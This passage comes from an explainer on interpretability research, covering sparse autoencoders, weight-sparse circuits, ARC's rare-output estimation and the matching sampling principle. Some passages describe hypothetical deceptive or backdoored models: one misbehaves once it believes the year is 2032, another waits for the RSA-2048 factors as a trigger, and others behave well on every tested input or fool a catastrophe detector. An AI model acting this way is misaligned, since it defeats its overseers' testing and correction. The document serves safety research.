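TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offset b to make the rebuilt activations x̂ as close as possible to x.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations five-sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero. The team considered this score misleading, because zeroing does so much damage that even a very poor explanation scores well.

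The 10% figure also overstates the explanation's success in some ways. The team replaced the activations at only one point and ran the rest of GPT-4 as usual. The replacement used the features themselves, not descriptions that a person could read, and such descriptions tend to be too broad. The team cites a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation of this feature that covered every use of "stop".

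An autoencoder can rebuild activations accurately without finding any structure in them. The team points out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could have a separate one for every possible list of activations. This lookup table would recover all of the loss with only one feature active at a time.

### Tracing circuits through a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes them. A *transcoder* is a similar network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature found at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. A *replacement model* uses transcoders in place of the original model's MLP layers. Researchers can then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows which features influenced which others in producing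 a particular output.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to find circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, but that the graphs don't fully explain where attention heads attend. The general connections between features are also too noisy to give a clear picture, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt, whereas an explanation of average loss would have to hold across prompts.

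A replacement model can also match the original network's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose a network first computes whether x and y are both on, then combines the result with z to check whether all three are on. A cross-layer transcoder could use one feature that detects all three directly and writes the answer into the later layer. The outputs would match on every input, so the replacement would recover all of the loss, but the intermediate step would be missing. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this failure in a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew. The transcoders turned multi-step circuits into sums of single-step ones.

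Researchers may be able to trace circuits without a replacement model. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Using the original neurons avoids the error of reconstructing activations, but researchers still need to check that a proposed circuit is the one the model uses.

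### Transformers with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to make the network itself easier to explain. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so that each neuron had few connections to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 0.86. They froze every other component at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Freezing only the circuit's components badly damaged performance on the task.

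One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

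Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists, since two open brackets make up 20% of ten tokens but only 2% of a hundred. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Here the explanation added to the measurement by letting the researchers predict the failure.

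These circuits explain performance on narrow tasks, not the models' overall training loss. The team interpreted three of them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models. It hopes to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, but even getting past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable is still difficult.

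The team also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

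*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This comes closer to explaining a whole network, though some weights remain unexplained.

### Circuits that the original network doesn't use

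Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the search could also find circuits for things the model didn't do.

In one task, the model reads the start of a sentence about a named person and must continue it with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 components that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 components for a similar loss.

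The search itself can therefore produce a low loss. Choosing 30 components out of 10,000, for example, would take about 290 bits, which surprise accounting would count as part of the explanation. Drori also cites earlier work in which a similar search found parts of a randomly weighted network that performed well on vision tasks. The weights had not been trained, so the low loss must come from the choice of parts.

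Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him" because the pronoun refers to the first person named. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender also worked. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. On new sentences with two people of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0. The full model gave it an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the same shortcut.

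These results count against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori had also frozen unused components at zero instead of at their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that using averages might have made the circuits more faithful. The circuits would then have had around 100 components for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

A researcher who works on *parameter decomposition* reported similar problems in a comment on Drori's post. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues developed this method in two 2025 papers. It splits a network's weights into a sum of simple components, optimized so that each output depends on as few of them as possible. Keeping every component recovers the network's full performance, so the important measure is how many components one can remove on a given input without changing the result.

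Removing many components at once can hide their importance. Suppose five components add 6, 5, −4, −3 and −2 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 2. Removing the 6, the −4 and the −2 leaves the total at 2, so a search for the important components might keep only the 5 and the −3. If the other three were irrelevant, removing any combination of them would leave the total unchanged, but removing the 6 alone would change it to −4.

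The parameter decomposition researchers therefore began removing random subsets of components during training, and later had an adversary choose the most damaging subsets. The adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because if it could choose separately for each input, it could exploit random noise and break even a correct explanation. This test is much stricter than measuring the loss recovered after a single substitution, but an explanation that passes it may still be long or unreadable.

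### Whether people need to understand the explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate two standards that the tests above often don't distinguish. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Loss recovered only partly measures behavioural faithfulness, because two networks can have the same average loss but different outputs.

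Ayonrinde and Jaburi also name an assumption behind the search for readable explanations, the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true. They offer the principle as a conjecture, don't argue for it, and leave others to define which systems it covers.

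The best evidence for optimism comes from small networks. Transformers learn a method for modular addition that nobody designed and that people would not normally use, but researchers could follow it once they found it. Someone who understands a circuit can also think of new situations in which it might fail, as the OpenAI team did with long lists, and can recognise a worrying mechanism without having defined "worrying" in advance. A partial explanation may be enough for this.

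There is less reason to expect human-readable explanations to recover all of a large model's loss. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a model 1% of the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people do. Some of the reduction in loss must therefore come from patterns that people don't use when predicting tokens, though they might understand those patterns if shown them.

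The length of an explanation is a problem even if every part of it is understandable. For the hypothetical model with a billion 16-bit weights, a complete explanation could take up to 16 billion bits, about the plain text of 2,000 long books. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and say researchers might need automated tools to make sense of them. They also acknowledge that such models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

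ARC's approach doesn't depend on explanatory optimism, because its explanations are for algorithms to use and can contain any number of alien concepts. Redwood Research saw the same advantage in 2022, and suggested that formally comparing explanations might reveal a deceptive model even if nobody understood the explanations. Loss recovered also falls short of what ARC asks for, because measuring the loss after a substitution still requires running a network on data.

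However, nobody can check ARC's explanations by reading them. Drori exposed the pronoun shortcut by working out what other method could solve the examples and testing sentences where that method would fail. If a search produced a similar shortcut as part of an explanation with billions of numbers, ARC would need a formal criterion that rejected it without anyone knowing what to look for.

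## 2024 to 2025: Setting random sampling as the standard to match

Researchers need another way to judge an explanation that nobody can read. In 2025 ARC settled on a practical test. An algorithm given the explanation should estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as one can by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. ARC arrived at this test by working on how to estimate the probability of an output so rare that it never appears in testing, which ordinary sampling can't do.

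### Outputs too rare to sample

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that looks for the current year in everything it reads. It behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Catching this by testing would require an input that convinces the model it is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model could notice other inconsistencies.

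*Low probability estimation* makes the tester's job easier. The tester writes a recipe for random inputs instead of one convincing input, and leaves the details that are hard to get right, such as the president's name, to chance. A tiny fraction of these inputs might be convincing. Suppose an algorithm finds three neurons that each fire when one detail is right, and determines that the model would misbehave if all three fired. It could estimate the probability that all three fire without finding an input that makes them fire.

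Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several alternatives to ordinary sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model would give a particular token the highest score and so output it. They generated inputs from eight recipes, including hexadecimal strings, English words and pieces of Python code. For each recipe, they chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

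Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes some input 1,000 times as likely, a hit on that input counts as only 1/1,000. The simpler method adjusts each input token's probability separately, according to how much that token raises the target's score. It can miss combinations, for example when the target scores highly only if the last two tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score.

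The other two methods don't need to find an input that triggers the event. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), records the network's final activations on n random inputs and splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every a with every b. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and sorting lets the method count those that trigger the event without checking each one.

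QLD's advantage over ordinary sampling depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. If an event with probability p depends on only one part, QLD needs about 1/p samples, the same as ordinary sampling. If both parts contribute equally, it needs about 1/√p. When p is 10⁻⁸, that reduces the number of samples from about 100 million to about 10,000.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the formula r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average scores were as follows (lower is better):

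| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess replaces ordinary sampling, which would nearly always have found nothing. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every size. Even the best score on the four-layer model, 1.48, is what a method would get if its estimates were all about 11 times too high, or all about 4 times too low.

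Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. The remaining error must therefore have come from wrongly assuming that the two parts were independent.

The ranking may also depend on the scoring formula. Many estimates were 0, which the formula penalizes infinitely, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is 0. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

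Parulekar and Liu also added their own method, which approaches the rare event through a series of easier thresholds. A probability of 10⁻⁸, for instance, could be split into eight steps that each have a probability of 1/10. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model, but QLD did better when underestimates counted much more. The new method uses the network's activations, but it still relies on sampling from a distribution fitted to them.

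ARC had theoretical reasons not to settle for importance sampling, which fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also amounts to *adversarial training*, the existing practice of finding bad inputs and training on them, whereas training it to lower an estimate like QLD's would be new.

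### Objections to the task

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC and now works at the European AI Office, doubts that low probability estimation can do what ARC needs. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he considers the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a great many unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. When he wrote, ARC's only results on the problem were QLD, which had performed worse than importance sampling, and a theorem about a toy setting that he thought had little practical relevance.

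Understanding the model might not be enough, because the probability also depends on the inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². But if one in a hundred of the extremely unkind prompts also has the other two properties, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 250,000 times higher. This correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about it.

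According to Matolcsi, ARC answers that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own. If the weights encode a correlation between unkind and untrue prompts, the explanation should capture it, and otherwise ARC doesn't need to know about it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but points out that it makes the estimates much less useful for predicting ordinary accidents, because a model's weights probably don't encode how often it will meet a prompt that makes it misbehave.

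Matolcsi also never worked out what ARC meant by what a model "knows". On the clearest reading, a scheming model has some estimate of how likely its trigger is to appear, and ARC wants to extract that estimate. But this is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he doesn't see how tracking probabilities through the network would help solve it.

He is more optimistic about using the estimates as a training signal, at least with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. An attacker would look for input distributions with a high estimated probability of catastrophe, and training would push the estimates down. But realistic distributions are hard to describe, and training might lower the estimate without making the model safer. A model could also wait for a trigger that no ordinary distribution would include, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has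 factored. The right factors would be so improbable under any distribution the developers could sample from today that training would have almost no effect on this behavior.

ARC hopes to handle such cases by describing distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". A future estimator might work from the description without needing an example, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

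### Why ARC wanted a benchmark

*Competing with sampling*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2025, describes the training plan that would use such estimates. Developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0). They search for input distributions on which the detector's average output is high, while training the model to lower that average. The detector could be fooled, a separate problem that ARC hopes to address with mechanistic anomaly detection. But even with a perfect detector, developers would need a good estimate of its average output, and sampling is far too slow to provide one if catastrophes are rare.

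ARC gives an example of how understanding a network could help. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the model and the inputs makes them independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about 3 million.

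Three million samples is a bare minimum. With a million samples per condition, we would expect one hit for each, and about three times in four, at least one condition would have no hits, making the estimate 0. With 100 million samples per condition, the estimate would typically be within about 20% of the truth, and the total of 300 million would still be far below 10¹⁸.

Before 2025, ARC had no clear way to decide when an estimation method was good enough. Hilton says it was also hard to see why an explanation had to meet any particular formal requirement, such as a low total surprise in bits. If ARC instead defines an explanation by the estimates it makes possible, the reason for each requirement is obvious. Sampling is a natural standard for those estimates because it works on any network and its accuracy is easy to calculate.

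### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle* (MSP). In the Alignment Research Center's first version, M is a network architecture, θ is its weights, and M_θ(x) is the network's output, a single number, on a random input x. The task is to estimate the average output, E[M_θ(x)]. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for any weights θ, there is an explanation π with a length of at most a constant times the number of weights. For every tolerance ε above 0, G must then meet three conditions:

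1. It takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)], where Var is the variance of the output across inputs.
3. It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions hold G to the time and accuracy of random sampling. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of Var/N, which is ε² Var when N = 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, G can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 outputs.

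The inputs in this statement are random bits, but they can represent realistic inputs. For example, the first part of M can be a program that turns random bits into pictures of animals, and the rest can be a network that classifies the pictures.

ARC limits the length of π because it wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights, using a similar amount of compute. ARC also thinks this length is enough, because an object with far more structure than its size allowed would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

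### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition, the conjecture would be trivial, because G could run the network on random inputs. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although Hilton says that its researchers can confidently classify most cases. The term roughly means what ARC's 2022 paper called "deductive". A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For example, if a network chooses between ten numbers, ARC counts 10% as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

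Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from 2026, gives a more useful rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't treat them as correlated in general. By this rule QLD isn't fully mechanistic, because it learns the distribution of activations from sampled runs.

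The post illustrates the rule with prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 480 with an even number of factors and 520 with an odd number, for a total of −40. A sampling estimator returns −40/1,000 = −0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts at 0, on the presumption that the values are unrelated and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Under that presumption, the 1,000 known values give no information about the others, so the estimator returns −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004.

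If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, while the average of 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is then about a thousand times more accurate. But it could be badly wrong if the values are related. ARC claims that in that case there would be an argument showing how they are related, and that adding it to π would correct the estimate.

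The estimator may pick its 1,000 numbers at random, because the rule is about how it uses the results. ARC wants this rule because a deceptive model might behave well on every input anyone tries, and so might parts of it. An estimator that never extrapolates from good behaviour can't be fooled this way.

### Stopping the explanation from containing the answer

The first version of the principle has an obvious flaw, because the explanation π can just contain the network's average output, which G can then return.

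ARC's solution is to ask many questions about the same network. The network now receives two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The explanation can depend on the weights but not on c. The second condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

For a language model, c could be a topic and x the random choices that produce a passage about it. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, and no explanation of the permitted length could list the answers for all of them. With only a few possible contexts, π could still list the answers, so the repair depends on there being many.

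G only has to be accurate on average over c, because some contexts may be impossibly hard. For instance, if c can be any computer program, some choices will have structure that π can't describe, since π was fixed before anyone chose c. ARC endorses this version of the principle.

For a random network, the weights are the context and there is no θ. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that G then needs no explanation, because a random network has no structure to point out. ARC began with such cases, and in 2025 it reported early results for random half-spaces and random MLPs, and partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer.

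The principle becomes much more ambitious if M can run any computer program for up to a million steps. An estimator for this architecture would work for every other one, since a program can imitate any network. In another version, the program is the random context and G gets no explanation. G's estimates must still converge on the right answer for every program as its computing time grows, so G would probably have to search for structure on its own. ARC calls this version "arguably bold".

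The tolerance ε is also almost unnecessary. A new network can run the old one on m random inputs and average the results. This divides the variance by m, so matching one run of the new network is the same as matching m runs of the old one. The equivalence is imperfect because the same estimator has to work for every m.

A similar argument suggests that mechanistic estimates should also match more sophisticated kinds of sampling. Importance sampling, for example, uses random numbers to produce an estimate, so one can treat the procedure as a network that takes those numbers as input. The network's average output is the quantity we want, and the MSP implies that some mechanistic estimator matches the procedure's accuracy. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure if it is given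 information about how the weights came about. The paper points out that one could then estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### Building the explanation during training

The principle so far is only that a good explanation exists, but an explanation is useful only if it can be found. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights θ. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. The conjecture is that for every T, there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π, with a running time at most a constant multiple of T's. G must then match sampling on average over both the seed and the context.

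Because E has the seed, it can follow the training run and add to the explanation as training adds structure to the weights. A finished network alone may be much harder to explain. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, which an algorithm may be unable to detect efficiently without a hint.

If E takes as long as T, producing and explaining a network takes twice as long as producing it alone. ARC considers this extra time small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. However, the conjecture allows E to take any constant multiple of T's running time, and a multiple of 100 would probably make the method impractical for the largest models.

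This version is a more precise form of ARC's conjecture from 2022 that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The earlier version of the MSP is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can pick the most difficult weights possible and E can pick the most helpful explanation.

### Matching in the worst case, beating in practice

ARC's second example shows why it expects a mechanistic estimator to match sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect this difference after about 10,000 runs.

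One possible cause is that gates share inputs, so their outputs are correlated. Given an explanation that includes this, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first 10 input bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation should include the fact that only these 10 bits matter, but not the 49% figure, which is an accident and not part of the structure. G can compute that figure exactly by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. An estimator with no information about the circuit would have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider.

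If G is limited to 512 runs, it checks half of the combinations and assumes that the rest average 0.5. Its typical error is then about 0.011, half the 0.022 for 512 random samples. In this example, G's relative advantage is larger with either more or fewer runs.

G's advantage here is no more than a factor of two because the average depends on many effectively random results, and the only way to learn them is to compute them. ARC expects such cases for many networks and budgets, so its principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. But it hopes that one that does so even in these cases will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit. The three one-in-a-million conditions are an extreme example of how much structure can help.

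Low probability estimation depends on that hope, but the principle doesn't imply it. If an event has probability p, the variance of the detector's output is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about p/N in the time N runs take. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. An estimator could therefore return 0 for any event too rare to sample and still match sampling. It has to do better than ARC's standard to be useful for preventing catastrophes.

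### What the principle asks of an explanation of low loss

A network's training loss is also an average over inputs, so the MSP applies to it. Sampling already measures this average well. Suppose a language model's loss averages 3 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 3 nats across tokens. The average over 10,000 random tokens will typically be within 0.03 nats of the true loss. We would learn nothing more about the loss's value from an equally accurate mechanistic estimate.

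But such an estimate would be very hard to make without explaining the low loss. With no explanation, an estimator starts from the chance level of about 10.8 nats. To match 10,000 samples, it has to get within about 0.03 nats of the true loss, so the explanation has to account for nearly all of the 7.8-nat gap between chance and the true loss. Running the network on some of the data hardly helps, because the result for one token gives no information about the others. If the training data has 100 billion tokens, checking 10,000 of them lowers a mechanistic estimate by less than a millionth of a nat. Matching more samples requires a more accurate estimate, and therefore usually a more detailed explanation.

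This is a stricter standard than the fraction of loss recovered, and it avoids some of the arbitrary choices in surprise accounting.

Since low loss depends partly on facts about text, an estimator also needs information about the data. Some of this information, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, cannot be worked out mechanistically. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore allows estimators to sample the data, provided that they analyse the network mechanistically. It argues that training has optimised the network's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. ARC had spent very little time on the details by 2026.

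The practical benefits would come from answering questions that sampling can't. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for random MLPs, the estimation error was sometimes under 30% for events 100 times too rare to sample with the same computation. If an estimator could do something similar for a trained language model, the explanation of the model's average loss might also show where the model would fail.

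### Taking the explanation on trust

None of these versions requires G to check that π is true. By contrast, the verifier in the computational no-coincidence conjecture must reject nearly all random circuits, no matter what explanation it receives. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for not requiring checks in the "train and explain" version.

First, a solution would come with a guarantee of accuracy, averaged over training runs. If the procedure E reliably produces explanations that lead to good estimates, developers can rely on it without verifying each explanation.

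The other reason is that some true and useful explanations have no short proof. Suppose T generates a million random circuits, each depending on 10 input bits, and keeps the one with the highest average output. Chance alone would make that circuit's average about 0.58 instead of 0.5. E has observed the search, so it can write in π that this circuit had the highest average of a million. G can then use 0.58 as its starting estimate, even if it has time for only a few runs. But nothing in the circuit's structure shows that it was selected this way, so G has to rely on E's claim.

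This complicates the rule that an explanation should describe structure and leave out accidents. ARC refines the rule so that π should leave out anything that happened purely by chance but include an unusual result that training selected for. ARC applies the same reasoning to the version without an explaining algorithm, where the weights could be the worst of all possible choices and π may simply include that fact.

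ARC thinks that if G had to verify its explanations, it would need more time by a factor equal to the size of θ, to make up for all the ways of choosing unlucky weights. For a model the size of GPT-3, matching a single run of the network could then take as long as 175 billion runs. ARC prefers the version without verification partly because it doesn't expect anyone to have that much compute.

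## 2026: Random networks, where estimation without sampling works

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first met its new standard on untrained networks. Every network starts with random weights, so an algorithm that follows a network through training needs a way to estimate how it behaves at the start. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and the inductive step would be a small update to the explanation after each step of training.

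A random network also needs no explanation, so ARC could work on it without first deciding what an explanation looks like.

### The problem

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* concerns MLPs with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. The network's *width* is n and its *depth* is L. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and each input from one with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average of each output over this distribution of inputs.

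The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network, whereas most of the theory of wide random networks fixes an input and averages over all the weights a network might have had. Here that average would be zero, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive. A particular network's averages over inputs differ from zero and depend on every weight.

The outputs have a variance of around 1, so sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². One run takes about n² operations per layer, so for a fixed depth the total is proportional to n²/ε².

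### One neuron at a time

Suppose the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s². Half the time the input is negative and the ReLU outputs 0. The average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.40s. The average squared output is s²/2, half the average squared input, because the input distribution is symmetric around 0. The output's variance is therefore s²/2 − s²/(2π), or about 0.34s².

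Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of n inputs. Its squared weights sum to about n × 2/n = 2, so s² is about 2. After the ReLU, the neuron's output has an average of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. The algorithm has access to the weights, so it can use each neuron's actual sum of squares instead of 2.

A neuron in the second layer adds up n of these outputs, again multiplied by known weights. The average of this sum is the weighted sum of the outputs' averages, which is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. Its variance is about 2 × 0.68 = 1.36 if the first-layer neurons are independent. Because many small contributions make up the sum, its distribution is close to a bell curve, whatever the individual contributions look like. A bell curve with mean 0.8 and variance 1.36 has an average of 0.97 after the ReLU, and one with mean −0.8 and the same variance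 has an average of 0.17.

Repeating this calculation up to the output gives an estimate without running the network on any input. The paper calls this method mean propagation. ARC's 2022 version tracked only averages, while this one also carries forward a single number for the typical variance in each layer.

### What correlations add

The neurons in a layer aren't independent, because they share inputs. In the first layer, two neurons typically have a covariance of about 2/√n before the ReLU, which is 0.125 for a width of 256. To a good approximation, the ReLU multiplies this covariance by both neurons' chances of being positive, each one half, which reduces it to about 0.03.

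That is small, but a second-layer neuron combines 256 outputs, and every pair of them contributes to its variance. Together, the covariances typically move that variance about 0.09 above or below 1.36. Ignoring them therefore gives the wrong average after the ReLU, and the error passes to later layers. Covariance propagation, which ARC described in 2022, avoids this error by carrying forward the covariance of every pair.

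Some relations don't appear in any pair. *Cumulants* extend averages and covariances to larger groups. The first-order cumulant of X, written κ(X), is its average, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. The third-order cumulant is whatever remains of the average product of three quantities after the smaller groups have had their effect:

average of XYZ = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

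For two fair bits and a third that is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1, the first four terms add up to 1/8, but the true average of the product is 0, so the third-order cumulant is −1/8. Higher orders work the same way, with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into groups.

If quantities jointly follow a bell curve, all their cumulants of third order and above are zero. These higher cumulants therefore measure how far a layer's activations are from a bell curve. They are zero for the inputs, but the first ReLU makes some of them nonzero because it removes the negative side of the distribution. For the single neuron above, the third-order cumulant after the ReLU is about 0.33s³.

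### Cumulant propagation

The full algorithm chooses a highest order, K, and carries the cumulants up to that order through the network:

1. It starts from the inputs, which each have a variance of 1. All their other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, it computes the cumulants of the weighted sums. For the third order, κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) is the sum of W_ia W_jb W_kc κ(x_a, x_b, x_c) over all choices of a, b and c. This step adds no error of its own.
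3. At each ReLU, it replaces the function with a series of polynomials suited to that neuron's mean and variance, called a *Hermite expansion*. The cumulants of a polynomial follow from the cumulants of its input, and the algorithm keeps only the largest terms.
4. At the output, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

The algorithm can stop at a low order because, in wide networks, cumulants shrink quickly as their order increases. In a network of width n, a typical cumulant of r different neurons has size roughly n^(−(r−1)/2). For a width of 256, ignoring constant factors, that is 1/16 for pairs, 1/256 for groups of three and 1/4,096 for groups of four.

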